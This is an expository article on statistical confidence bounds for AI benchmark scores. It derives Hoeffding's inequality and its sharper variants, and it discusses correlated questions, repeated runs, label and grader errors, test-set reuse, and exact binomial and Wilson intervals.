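# Confidence bounds on average evaluation scores from Hoeffding's inequality and a partition of the inputs

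## What a confidence bound on an average score says

An evaluation runs an AI model on a finite set of inputs, such as exam questions or coding tasks, and reports the average score. That average depends partly on luck, because another set of questions of the same kind would have produced a different number. Most people who read the result want to know the model's average score over all inputs of that kind, which nobody can observe. A confidence bound is a range for this unobserved average, which an evaluator computes from the observed scores by a rule with a known error rate. Some of these rules use Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 theorem about averages of bounded quantities, and work for test sets of any size. If the evaluator also divides the inputs into groups, the same theorem gives a bound for each group and, under a further assumption, for untested inputs.

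### The setting

The evaluator fixes a model, its prompt and its settings before looking at any scores. The evaluator draws $n$ inputs independently from a probability distribution $D$, which specifies how often each possible input occurs, and gives the model's output on each a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. A right answer typically scores 1 and a wrong one 0, with partial credit where the test allows it. A loss is one minus a score, so the same bounds apply to losses.

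The sample mean $\hat R$ is the average score on the $n$ inputs actually tested. The expected score $R$ is the model's average score over the whole of $D$:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad R = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[s(x)].$$

When every score is 0 or 1, most of the literature calls $R$ accuracy. If the model answers the same input differently on different runs, $R$ also averages over that randomness.

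This view of tests is fairly recent in AI. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) asks researchers to imagine that a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population, and to treat the average score over that population as the quantity to estimate. *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (Anthropic, 2024), a plain-language companion to the paper, calls this population the "question universe".

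The bound requires independent draws, and common benchmarks violate this requirement. Reading-comprehension tests include several questions about each passage, so a model that misreads a passage loses points on all of its questions. For DROP, one such benchmark, Miller computed a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a sample mean) of 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping and 0.44 without. A cautious evaluator would treat each passage's average score as one draw, which makes $n$ the number of passages. Repeated runs on the same question aren't independent draws from $D$ either. Ten runs on each of 100 questions count as 100 draws, and entering them as 1,000 makes the interval too narrow.

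Some readers of a benchmark score want to know how the model does on these particular questions rather than $R$, perhaps because the benchmark is a published standard. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates "benchmark accuracy" on the fixed set from "generalized accuracy" over the wider population, and notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives an extreme case. Suppose a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Every rerun gives exactly 0.5, so the score on the fixed set has no sampling error, yet a fresh set of problems could easily give 0.47 or 0.53. The bounds on $R$ allow for this variation between sets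 of problems, so they are wider than they need to be for a fixed benchmark.

### What the 95% refers to

A symmetric confidence interval runs from $\hat R - \epsilon$ to $\hat R + \epsilon$, so $\epsilon$ is its half-width. The failure probability $\delta$ is the largest chance the evaluator will accept of the procedure producing a false bound, meaning an interval that does not contain $R$. For 95% confidence, $\delta = 0.05$.

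*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) gives an example that fits this set-up. Each input is a pair of responses to one prompt, and the model scores 1 if it ranks the preferred response higher. It does so on 720 of 1,000 independent pairs, so the sample mean is 0.72. Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of 0.043 at $\delta = 0.05$, so the interval for $R$ is 0.677 to 0.763.

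The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that $R$ lies between 0.677 and 0.763. Suppose a thousand teams each draw their own 1,000 inputs from $D$, test the same model and compute an interval by the same rule. $R$ is the same for every team, but the intervals differ. Coverage is how often, over such repetitions, the interval contains $R$, and here it is at least 95%. On average, therefore, at most 50 of the thousand intervals miss $R$, and a team usually cannot tell from its own data whether its interval is one of them.

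*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) shows why the distinction matters with a deliberately silly procedure. Given two observations, the procedure reports an interval containing every number if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. It has 50% coverage, but nobody who has seen the data would put the chance that the reported interval is right at 50%, because they can see whether it is right. Hoeffding's interval is far more sensible, but its guarantee has the same logical form. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that a statement about the probability that $R$ lies in one particular interval also needs a prior distribution, which gives the plausibility of each value of $R$ before the test.

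Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including researchers and statistics teachers.

Hoeffding's interval is a finite-sample bound, so its stated coverage holds at every $n$. The more common interval, which approximates the distribution of the sample mean by a normal curve, is usually narrower but reaches its stated coverage only as $n$ grows. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that, at 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value 92.5% of the time.

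A bound that is valid at every sample size may still be useless at small ones. For example, with seven inputs and a sample mean of 0.5, Hoeffding's 95% interval runs from 0 to 1. This bound is vacuous, meaning that it excludes no possible average score.

### Cells, and four different questions

$R$ is a single number for the whole distribution, so it doesn't show how scores vary across inputs. A partition divides all possible inputs into $K$ groups, called cells, so that every input belongs to exactly one. The cell mass $p_k$ is the probability that a random input from $D$ falls in cell $k$, and $n_k$ is the number of the $n$ test inputs in that cell.

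Subjects make a natural partition of an exam. Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark, has 2,500 questions, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) counts 182 with physics as their subject. So $n_k = 182$ for the physics cell, and if the exam were a random sample from $D$, the natural estimate of that cell's mass would be 182/2,500, or about 7.3%. The count rises to 228 with finer categories such as biophysics and atmospheric physics included, which is a reminder that somebody has to fix the borders of the cells. If $R_k$ is the expected score inside cell $k$, the overall expected score is the weighted average

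$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k R_k.$$

With this notation it is possible to separate four questions that a single benchmark score tends to blur.

One question is how well the model does on average over $D$, the distribution the test inputs came from. Here the target is $R$, and an interval like Li's estimates it directly.

Someone else may ask how well the model does in every cell. An expected score of 0.90 is compatible with 0.30 on a cell of mass 0.05, provided the other cells average about 0.93, so a good bound on $R$ does not rule out poor results for a person who only asks about that cell. Here the evaluator needs simultaneous bounds, meaning $K$ bounds that are all true together with 95% confidence. Computing an ordinary 95% interval for each cell is not enough, since the expected number of false intervals among twenty can be as high as one. For this reason, *Using Large Language Models as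 Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives two results for its experimental conditions, and the one that covers all conditions at once has an extra factor of $K$ inside a logarithm.

Another target is the average score under a different mix of inputs. NIST found that the chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, were particularly difficult for the 22 language models it tested, so a model's average on that benchmark depends on how much chemistry is in it. Suppose a model has an expected score of 0.9 in physics and 0.6 in chemistry. An even mix gives 0.75, and a mix with 80% chemistry gives 0.66. If the new mix has cell masses $q_k$, the target is $\sum_k q_k R_k$, and bounds on the separate $R_k$ give a bound on it. This works only if the distribution of inputs within each cell stays the same, so it covers a mix with more chemistry questions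 but not one with harder chemistry questions.

The hardest thing to bound is the score on inputs unlike those tested. Random sampling gives no information about a region of inputs that has zero probability under $D$, and little about a small part of a cell that the sample missed. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) encounters this problem when it considers sending each query to whichever of several language models suits it best. Grouping the queries into fixed clusters supports conclusions about the clusters, but conclusions about finer differences between queries require an assumption such as smoothness. The usual one is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the expected score can change as the input changes.

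Only the average over $D$ needs no partition. The other three bounds all start from cells.

### What no such bound covers

All of these bounds concern the scores the evaluator recorded, on inputs from the distribution the evaluator sampled. If the recorded scores are wrong, the interval still covers $R$ as often as stated, but $R$ is now the average of the wrong scores. Testing more inputs doesn't correct this, and in one respect makes it worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong number.

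Wrong labels can outweigh sampling error. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, passing 668 as published, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the verified version. For 2,500 independent questions, Hoeffding's half-width at 95% confidence is 2.7 points, so correcting the labels moved the scores by roughly three times that much. Label errors may affect the ranking of models less than their scores. On a sample from ImageNet-Hard, an image-recognition benchmark, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the order of models before and after correction, where 1 would mean an identical order.

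A faulty grader does similar damage, and when the grader is itself a language model the size of the error has a simple formula. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer and $q_0$ the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. Then the expected judged score is

$$R_{\text{judged}} = q_1 R_{\text{true}} + (1-q_0)(1-R_{\text{true}}).$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. A model with a true expected score of 0.50 then gets 0.60, and one with a true expected score of 0.90 gets 0.84. The two kinds of error cancel only at 0.75. An evaluator who knew these error rates exactly could undo the distortion by solving the formula for $R_{\text{true}}$. An interval of 0.677 to 0.763 for the judged score would become a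 valid interval of 0.628 to 0.772 for the true score, which is two-thirds wider. In practice, the error rates have to be estimated from a sample of answers that people have graded, which adds uncertainty.

The error rates also vary with the subject and with the model under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can make the worse model appear better with high confidence, as happened in one of Fiedler's comparisons.

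Graders written in ordinary code can also be wrong. The scorer in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) took the last option mentioned in a response as the answer, ignoring the line where the prompt had asked for it. Models lost points when they went on to explain why the other options were wrong. On one test this created a false gain of 29.8 points, which was 18 standard errors from zero and so would have looked real at any commonly used confidence level. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, are broken, some because their tests reject working code and others because their tests accept incomplete fixes.

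The remaining gap is between $D$ and the inputs the model will receive in use. An evaluator who samples at random from a log of real requests knows what $D$ is. A benchmark author usually doesn't, because the questions were written for the benchmark rather than sampled from a real population. Even a well-chosen test set can become less useful over time. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended against using that earlier programming benchmark because, by February 2026, so much of it had leaked into training data. A score on tasks a model has already seen is poor evidence of how it will perform on new ones. If use differs from the test only in how often each cell comes up, the evaluator can reweight the cells and keep a guarantee, but reweighting can't account for kinds of requests that the test distribution never contained.

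## Bounding one average with Hoeffding's inequality

Wassily Hoeffding published his inequality in 1963. It limits how often the average of independent quantities can land far from its expected value, and it needs only the number of quantities and the range in which each must lie. For $n$ independent scores between 0 and 1 with expected value $R$, and any $t > 0$,

$$\Pr(\hat R - R \ge t) \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

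With 1,000 questions and $t = 0.05$, the right-hand side is $e^{-5}$, about 0.0067. The sample mean therefore overstates $R$ by 5 points or more in fewer than 7 tests out of 1,000 on average. The same limit holds for sample means that are too low by 5 points or more. The evaluator doesn't need to know how hard the questions are or how the scores are distributed.

### The proof

Sutherland (2025), in *Concentration Inequalities*, builds the proof up from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity $X$ can be large:

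$$\Pr(X \ge c) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[X]}{c}.$$

Markov's inequality holds because $X$ is at least $c$ when the event $X \ge c$ happens and at least 0 otherwise, so the average of $X$ is at least $c$ times the probability of the event. The inequality is nearly useless when applied directly to the sample mean. If $R = 0.5$, the bound on the probability of a sample mean of 0.6 or more is 0.5/0.6, or about 83%, no matter how many questions the test has.

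It becomes much stronger on an exponential. Pick any $\lambda > 0$. Because the exponential function is increasing, the sample mean exceeds $R$ by $t$ or more exactly when $e^{\lambda \sum (s_i - R)}$ is at least $e^{\lambda n t}$. Markov's inequality then gives

$$\Pr(\hat R - R \ge t) \le e^{-\lambda n t}\, \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda \sum_i (s_i - R)}\right].$$

The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, and for independent scores the expectation of that product is the product of the expectations. So the last factor splits into $n$ factors, one for each score. The proof uses independence only at this step.

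Hoeffding's lemma limits the size of each factor. For a score between 0 and 1 with expected value $R$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda (s - R)}\right] \le e^{\lambda^2/8}.$$

The exponential curve bends upwards, so between 0 and 1 it lies on or below the straight line between its endpoints: $e^{\lambda s} \le 1 - s + s e^{\lambda}$. Taking expectations gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda s}] \le 1 - R + R e^{\lambda}$. The right-hand side is the exact value for a score with mean $R$ that is always 0 or 1, so all-or-nothing marking is the worst case and partial credit can only lower the expectation.

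Now let $\psi(\lambda) = \ln(1 - R + Re^{\lambda})$. Then $\psi(0) = 0$ and $\psi'(0) = R$. The second derivative is $\psi'(1 - \psi')$, which is at most 1/4 because $u(1-u) \le 1/4$ for every real $u$. By Taylor's theorem, $\psi(\lambda) \le \lambda R + \lambda^2/8$, and subtracting $\lambda R$ gives the lemma.

Putting the pieces together,

$$\Pr(\hat R - R \ge t) \le e^{-\lambda n t + n\lambda^2/8}.$$

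This inequality holds for every positive $\lambda$, so the evaluator can choose the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. The exponent has its minimum at $\lambda = 4t$, where it equals $-4nt^2 + 2nt^2 = -2nt^2$. With 1,000 questions and $t = 0.05$, the best value is $\lambda = 0.2$, which gives a bound of 0.0067. Half that value gives 0.024, and double that value gives 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

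For sample means that are too low, the same argument works on the losses $1 - s_i$. Adding the two failure chances, which is the simplest case of the union bound, gives

$$\Pr(|\hat R - R| \ge t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Applying Markov's inequality to the squared error is easier and gives Chebyshev's inequality, which is also valid but produces much wider intervals at high confidence. Sutherland compares the half-widths from Chebyshev's and Hoeffding's inequalities in standard errors. For test scores, the comparison applies when the standard deviation of a single score is 0.5, the largest possible. At $\delta = 0.01$, the half-width is 10.0 standard errors with Chebyshev's inequality and 3.3 with Hoeffding's, compared with 2.6 for an exactly normal sample mean. At $\delta = 0.00001$, the figures are 316, 4.9 and 4.4.

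### Half-widths and sample sizes

Setting $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$ equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the half-width, and solving for $n$ instead gives the number of inputs that a target half-width needs:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

At 95% confidence the half-width is about $1.358/\sqrt{n}$. Evaluators use benchmarks of widely varying sizes. The science benchmark GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. MATH-500 has 500 competition mathematics problems, and *Beyond Scores* (2026) uses it to predict how 41 models will do on questions they haven't answered. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, and the test set of MMLU, an older exam that spans dozens of subjects, has 14,042.

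| Benchmark | Questions | Half-width at 95% | Half-width at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 9.7 points | 11.6 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 6.1 points | 7.3 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 2.7 points | 3.3 points |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 1.1 points | 1.4 points |

These intervals are wide. A model that scores 80% on GPQA Diamond gets a 95% interval of about 70% to 90%. The width is partly due to Hoeffding's inequality ignoring how much the scores vary, and bounds that use the variance can give narrower intervals.

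The interval's width is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many questions. For 95% confidence, Li lists sample sizes of 185 for a half-width of 10 points, 738 for 5 points and 4,612 for 2 points. A half-width of 1 point takes 18,445 questions, which is more than the whole MMLU test set.

Raising the confidence level requires relatively little extra data, because $\delta$ enters the bound only through a logarithm. Moving from 95% to 99% multiplies the half-width by 1.20 at a fixed sample size, or the sample size by 1.44 at a fixed half-width. Moving from 95% to 99.9% at a fixed half-width roughly doubles the sample size and makes the failure probability fifty times smaller. An evaluator who makes many statements at once relies on this, because each statement must be very reliable.

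Some tests need only a one-sided bound. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train a language model on one part of their prompts and hold out the rest for a safety test. The test computes an upper confidence bound on the model's expected harmfulness. If the bound is above the tolerance, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. Their main version uses Student's t-test, which is exact only when the sample mean is normally distributed, and they offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. The one-sided Hoeffding bound has $\ln(1/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(2/\delta)$. With 500 prompts and harm scored from 0 to 1, this reduces the margin at 95% confidence from 0.061 to 0.055.

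Hoeffding's inequality requires scores with known limits. If scores run from $a$ to $b$, the half-width is proportional to $b - a$. Li also considers a score with no upper limit, the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for the preferred response to its probability for the rejected one. The evaluator can clip this score to a fixed range, but doubling the range quadruples the number of pairs needed for the same absolute error. The bound then applies to the average of the clipped scores, which may differ from the average of the original scores.

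### Questions that share a source

The half-widths in the table assume that every question is an independent draw. When questions share a passage, $n$ is the number of passages. For a reading test with 200 questions, five on each of 40 independently drawn passages, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the 40 passage averages and gives a half-width of 21.5 points. Entering $n = 200$ would give 9.6 points, but the inequality does not guarantee that half-width.

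Miller lists three benchmarks with this structure. DROP and RACE-H group their questions by passage, and MGSM translates each of its 250 mathematics problems into several languages. The last column gives the ratio Miller measured between the standard error that accounts for the grouping and the one that ignores it.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Half-width with n = questions (not valid) | Half-width with n = groups | Ratio of standard errors |
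|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 1.4 points | 5.6 points | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 2.3 points | 4.2 points | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 2.7 points | 8.6 points | 1.88 |

The correction does not account for how strongly scores within a group are related. On RACE-H, grouping the questions by passage raised the standard error by only 10%, so a model's success on one question about a passage only weakly predicted its success on another. Hoeffding's half-width still grows by 83%, because the bound must hold even for a model that gets every question on a passage right or every one wrong. Getting a narrower interval when dependence is weak requires a method that estimates the dependence from the data.

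When groups differ in size, as they often do, the average of the passage averages is no longer the benchmark score, because it gives a passage with two questions as much weight as one with eight. An evaluator who wants to keep the ordinary score can use the more general form of the inequality, which lets each independent term have its own range. If passage $c$ has $m_c$ of the $n$ questions, it can move the overall score by at most $m_c/n$, and the half-width becomes

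$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2} \sum_c \left(\frac{m_c}{n}\right)^2}.$$

With 20 passages of eight questions and 20 of two, this gives 25.0 points, compared with 21.5 for 40 equal passages. The interval covers the expected score on a test with those passage sizes.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative enough to absorb some dependence between scores, but strong dependence can still make the interval too narrow. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports data on this from GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of a school mathematics problem from one template. With 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.65 points when the problems came from 100 templates, 6.62 when they came from 20, and 9.24 when they came from 10. Hoeffding's half-width for $n = 100$ is 13.6 points in every case. If the scores are close to normal, the interval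 would still cover roughly 96% of the time at 20 templates, where the half-width is about two standard deviations. At 10 templates it is only about one and a half, and the "95%" interval would miss about one time in seven. Setting $n$ to the number of templates, 10, restores the guarantee but increases the half-width to 43 points.

Shared sources do not always matter this much. In the same paper, the standard deviation was 0.96 times its baseline value when 40 tasks from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified came from eight sources, five from each. An evaluator can't know how much shared sources will matter without earlier results on similar tasks.

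### Repeated attempts on one question

Many evaluators run each question several times. If the target is $R$, the extra attempts don't raise $n$. With 100 questions and ten attempts at each, the half-width is still 13.6 points, and setting $n = 1{,}000$ would wrongly give 4.3.

The repeats do make the sample mean more accurate, even though Hoeffding's formula can't register it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the variance of a score into data variance, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction variance, which comes from the model's randomness on a given question. With $K$ attempts per question, the variance of the sample mean is

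$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{data variance} + \frac{\text{prediction variance}}{K}\right).$$

Miller considers a case where the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance 1/6. A second attempt at each question removes a third of the total variance, and four attempts in total remove half. No number of attempts can remove more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

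Repeated runs often help less with real models. If two results for the same item have correlation $\rho$, then $K$ results carry as much information as $K/(1 + (K-1)\rho)$ independent ones, which never exceeds $1/\rho$. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applied this formula to language models that judged the same answer ten times, and found the ten judgments equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. On a code benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations between 0.59 and 0.95, depending on the model. By the same formula, ten runs are equivalent to between 1.05 and 1.58 independent runs.

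The gain from repeats also depends on the task. NIST describes two tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models' results for any one question were fairly consistent. Their results varied more from run to run when they judged whether an argument is logically valid, so repeats help more on that task.

Evaluators can also lower the model's temperature, a sampling setting, to make its answers less random. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, since it can change the quantity under study. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across a set of true/false questions, so its expected score is 2/3. At temperature zero it always gives its more probable answer, and its expected score rises to 3/4. An interval computed at temperature zero is therefore valid, but for a different $R$.

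The rule about $n$ changes if the evaluator only wants the average on the fixed benchmark. The questions are then constants, and only the model's runs are random. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require the scores to share a distribution, so every independent run counts toward $n$. Ten runs on each of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions give 1,980 scores and a half-width of 3.1 points for the model's expected score on those questions, but the half-width for the wider population of questions stays at 9.7 points.

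### Hypothetical populations and real pools

Most benchmark authors write or collect their questions rather than sampling them, so $R$ refers to the imagined population that Miller describes. The bound still holds if the questions behave like a random draw from that population, but nobody can list its members or check that the draw was fair. Anthropic says that conclusions should generally carry over to a new test if its questions have the same distribution of difficulty. It is reasonable to read the interval this way, as a rough guide to how much the score might have changed with another set of questions of the same kind, but it is weak evidence about scores on questions from a different author.

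A bound is better supported when the problems are sampled at random from a real pool. OpenAI's researchers chose the 500 problems in MATH-500 at random from the 5,000 in the original MATH test set, so we can use a score on the 500 to bound the score on all 5,000 without assuming a hypothetical population. However, the draws are not independent, because no problem can appear twice.

Hoeffding's same 1963 paper also covers sampling without replacement. Bardenet and Maillard (2015), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, restate his result that the expected value of any continuous convex function of a sum is no larger when the terms are drawn without replacement than when they are drawn with replacement. Because the exponential is convex, the step that needed independence becomes an inequality, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The half-width of 6.1 points remains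 valid, now for the average over the pool.

It is also wider than necessary, because each problem the evaluator tests leaves fewer untested. Serfling (1974) showed that for a pool of size $N$ the half-width can shrink by the factor

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{n-1}{N}}.$$

With 500 of the 5,000 problems, this reduces the half-width only from 6.1 points to 5.8, but with 2,500 problems it reduces it from 2.7 points to 1.9. For samples of more than half the pool, Bardenet and Maillard improved the factor slightly to $\sqrt{(1 - n/N)(1 + 1/n)}$, which reaches zero when the evaluator has tested every problem. With 4,000 of the 5,000 problems, the half-width is 1.0 point, compared with 2.1 without a correction.

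These corrections assume that each problem in the pool has one fixed score. If a model answers differently from run to run, its average score from a single pass through the entire pool still has some random error. The plain Hoeffding interval then remains valid for the model's expected score on the pool, but the narrower corrected interval may not be.

### Test sets that have already guided a choice

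Even when the questions are independent, Hoeffding's 95% guarantee can fail if the evaluator used the answers to decide which model to report. For example, if 100 models answer 500 true/false questions by tossing a coin, each has $R = 0.5$, and each model's 95% interval misses 0.5 less than 1% of the time. But the best of the 100 will typically score about 56%, and its interval will lie entirely above 0.5 more than a quarter of the time.

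Sutherland (2025) explains in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* that the proof fails because which model wins depends on all the test questions together, so the winner's scores on those questions are no longer independent. The same thing happens when a developer tries several prompts on a test set and keeps the best, or stops training when the test score peaks. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates the problem with a cartoon in which jelly beans are suspected of causing acne. Anyone who tests enough colours will eventually find one that appears linked to acne at the usual significance level.

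If the developer fixes the list of candidates before the test, a union bound over the list restores the guarantee but widens the interval. Otherwise, the straightforward remedy is to draw a fresh sample. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) applies this remedy to AI agents that propose changes to their own prompts, tools or memory. The developer freezes a proposed change before drawing the questions used to decide whether to adopt it. If the result leads to a revision, the revised version needs a new sample because it was based on results from the old one. At 738 questions for a half-width of 5 points, twenty successive revisions would use 14,760 questions, more than MMLU's entire test set.

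## Getting a narrower interval from the same samples

For 450 correct answers out of 500, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval of 83.9% to 96.1%, or 6.1 points either side of the sample mean. The normal interval, which most papers use when they report an interval, extends only 2.6 points either side. An evaluator can remove most of this difference using the same 500 answers and still keep Hoeffding's guarantee, which holds at every sample size.

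### Where the width comes from

The proof of Hoeffding's lemma replaces the second derivative of $\psi$ with its largest possible value, 1/4. At $\lambda = 0$ this derivative equals $R(1-R)$, the variance of a single pass/fail score. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, therefore describe Hoeffding's interval as assuming the worst-case variance. The variance is 1/4 only when $R = 0.5$, and it falls to 0.09 at $R = 0.9$.

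The normal interval uses the variance estimated from the scores, $\hat\sigma^2$:

$$\hat R \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{n}}.$$

| Expected score | Variance of one score | Hoeffding's half-width, in standard errors | Samples Hoeffding needs, relative to the normal interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.7 | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 0.09 | 4.5 | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 13.6 | 48 times |

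The factor is 1.9 at 50% because an exponential bound on the tail of a distribution is looser than the tail itself, so Hoeffding's interval extends to 2.7 standard errors instead of the normal curve's 1.96. The variance doesn't contribute at 50%, where it is exactly 1/4, but elsewhere the factor is also multiplied by the ratio of 1/4 to the true variance.

The evaluator can narrow Hoeffding's interval without any new assumption. As Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, point out, Hoeffding's 1963 paper already contained a sharper bound. It keeps the expression $1 - R + Re^{\lambda}$ from the proof instead of simplifying it to $\lambda^2/8$. Minimising over $\lambda$ then gives, for any $q$ above $R$,

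$$\Pr(\hat R \ge q) \le e^{-n\,\mathrm{kl}(q, R)}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(q, r) = q\ln\frac{q}{r} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-r}.$$

The two-sided interval contains every $r$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R, r) \le \ln(2/\delta)/n$. Since $\mathrm{kl}(q, r)$ is at least $2(q-r)^2$, this interval is never wider than the simple one. For 450 correct out of 500, it runs from 86.0% to 93.3%. Finding the endpoints takes a few lines of code, and the bound is also valid for partial credit. The simple formula is still useful for choosing a sample size, but there is little reason to report it after scoring.

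### Exact limits for pass/fail scores

If every score is 0 or 1 and the inputs are independent draws, the number of correct answers $S$ follows a binomial distribution, and the evaluator can use its probabilities directly. The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, does this. Its lower limit is the expected score at which $S$ or more correct answers would have probability $\delta/2$. Its upper limit is the expected score at which $S$ or fewer would have probability $\delta/2$. Software computes both from quantiles of the beta distribution:

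$$\text{lower} = B^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{\delta}{2};\, S,\, n-S+1\right), \qquad \text{upper} = B^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{\delta}{2};\, S+1,\, n-S\right).$$

For 450 correct out of 500, the interval is 87.0% to 92.5%, less than half as wide as Hoeffding's. It extends 3.0 points below the sample mean and 2.5 above, because the sample mean varies more by chance when the true score is 87.0% than when it is 92.5%.

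This interval's coverage is at least 95% at every sample size and usually somewhat higher. Voráček and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*, attribute the excess to $S$ taking only whole values, so the two tail probabilities can rarely equal $\delta/2$ exactly. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) simulated the common intervals for pass/fail scores and found the extra width modest. For pass/fail scores, this is the interval to choose when somebody will rely on the coverage guarantee.

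The gain is largest when failures are rare. Suppose a safety filter lets through none of 1,000 attacks. If its true failure rate were $r$, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-r)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% at $r = 0.30\%$, so the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.30%. The simple Hoeffding formula gives 3.9%, thirteen times as much, because it uses the worst-case variance of 1/4 even when all 1,000 results are identical. The sharper Hoeffding bound also gives 0.30%, because with no failures its exponential equals $(1-r)^n$.

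Someone planning a test can use the same calculation to find how many trials they need. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 failure-free trials with the exact method and 14,979 with the simple Hoeffding formula.

In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) use the exact upper limit in this way. They write a system prompt that makes a general-purpose language model act as a filter, and they accept the prompt only if the upper limit on its missed-attack rate is below a chosen target. When they compare several prompts, they divide the failure probability among them. With 300 attacks and none missed, the 95% limit is 1.0% for a single prompt and 2.0% for each prompt when twenty are compared.

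### Normal, Wilson and Bayesian intervals

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the estimated variance is zero, so the normal interval has no width. It implies a failure rate of exactly zero, which 1,000 trials can't establish. The same thing happens fairly often on small tests of strong models. A model with an expected score of 0.99 answers every question on a 100-question test correctly 37% of the time, and the normal interval then contains only 1. As a result, the nominal 95% interval contains the model's expected score in only about 63% of such tests.

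Bowyer and colleagues measured this problem across a range of models. They drew 100 true expected scores at random between 0 and 1 and, for each score, simulated 200 test sets at each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The coverage of 92.5% at 100 questions is an average over these expected scores, and coverage was much worse for scores near 0 and 1. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate the spread by resampling the observed scores, also fell short of their stated coverage. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to theirs, even on the small tests.

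Wilson's interval, from 1927, also approximates the sample mean by a normal curve, but it takes the variance at each candidate value $r$ instead of at the sample mean. It contains every $r$ that lies within $z\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$ of $\hat R$, where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Solving for $r$ gives the formula in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study that chose Wilson's method because several of its proportions were close to 0 or 1:

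$$\frac{\hat R + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat R(1-\hat R)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

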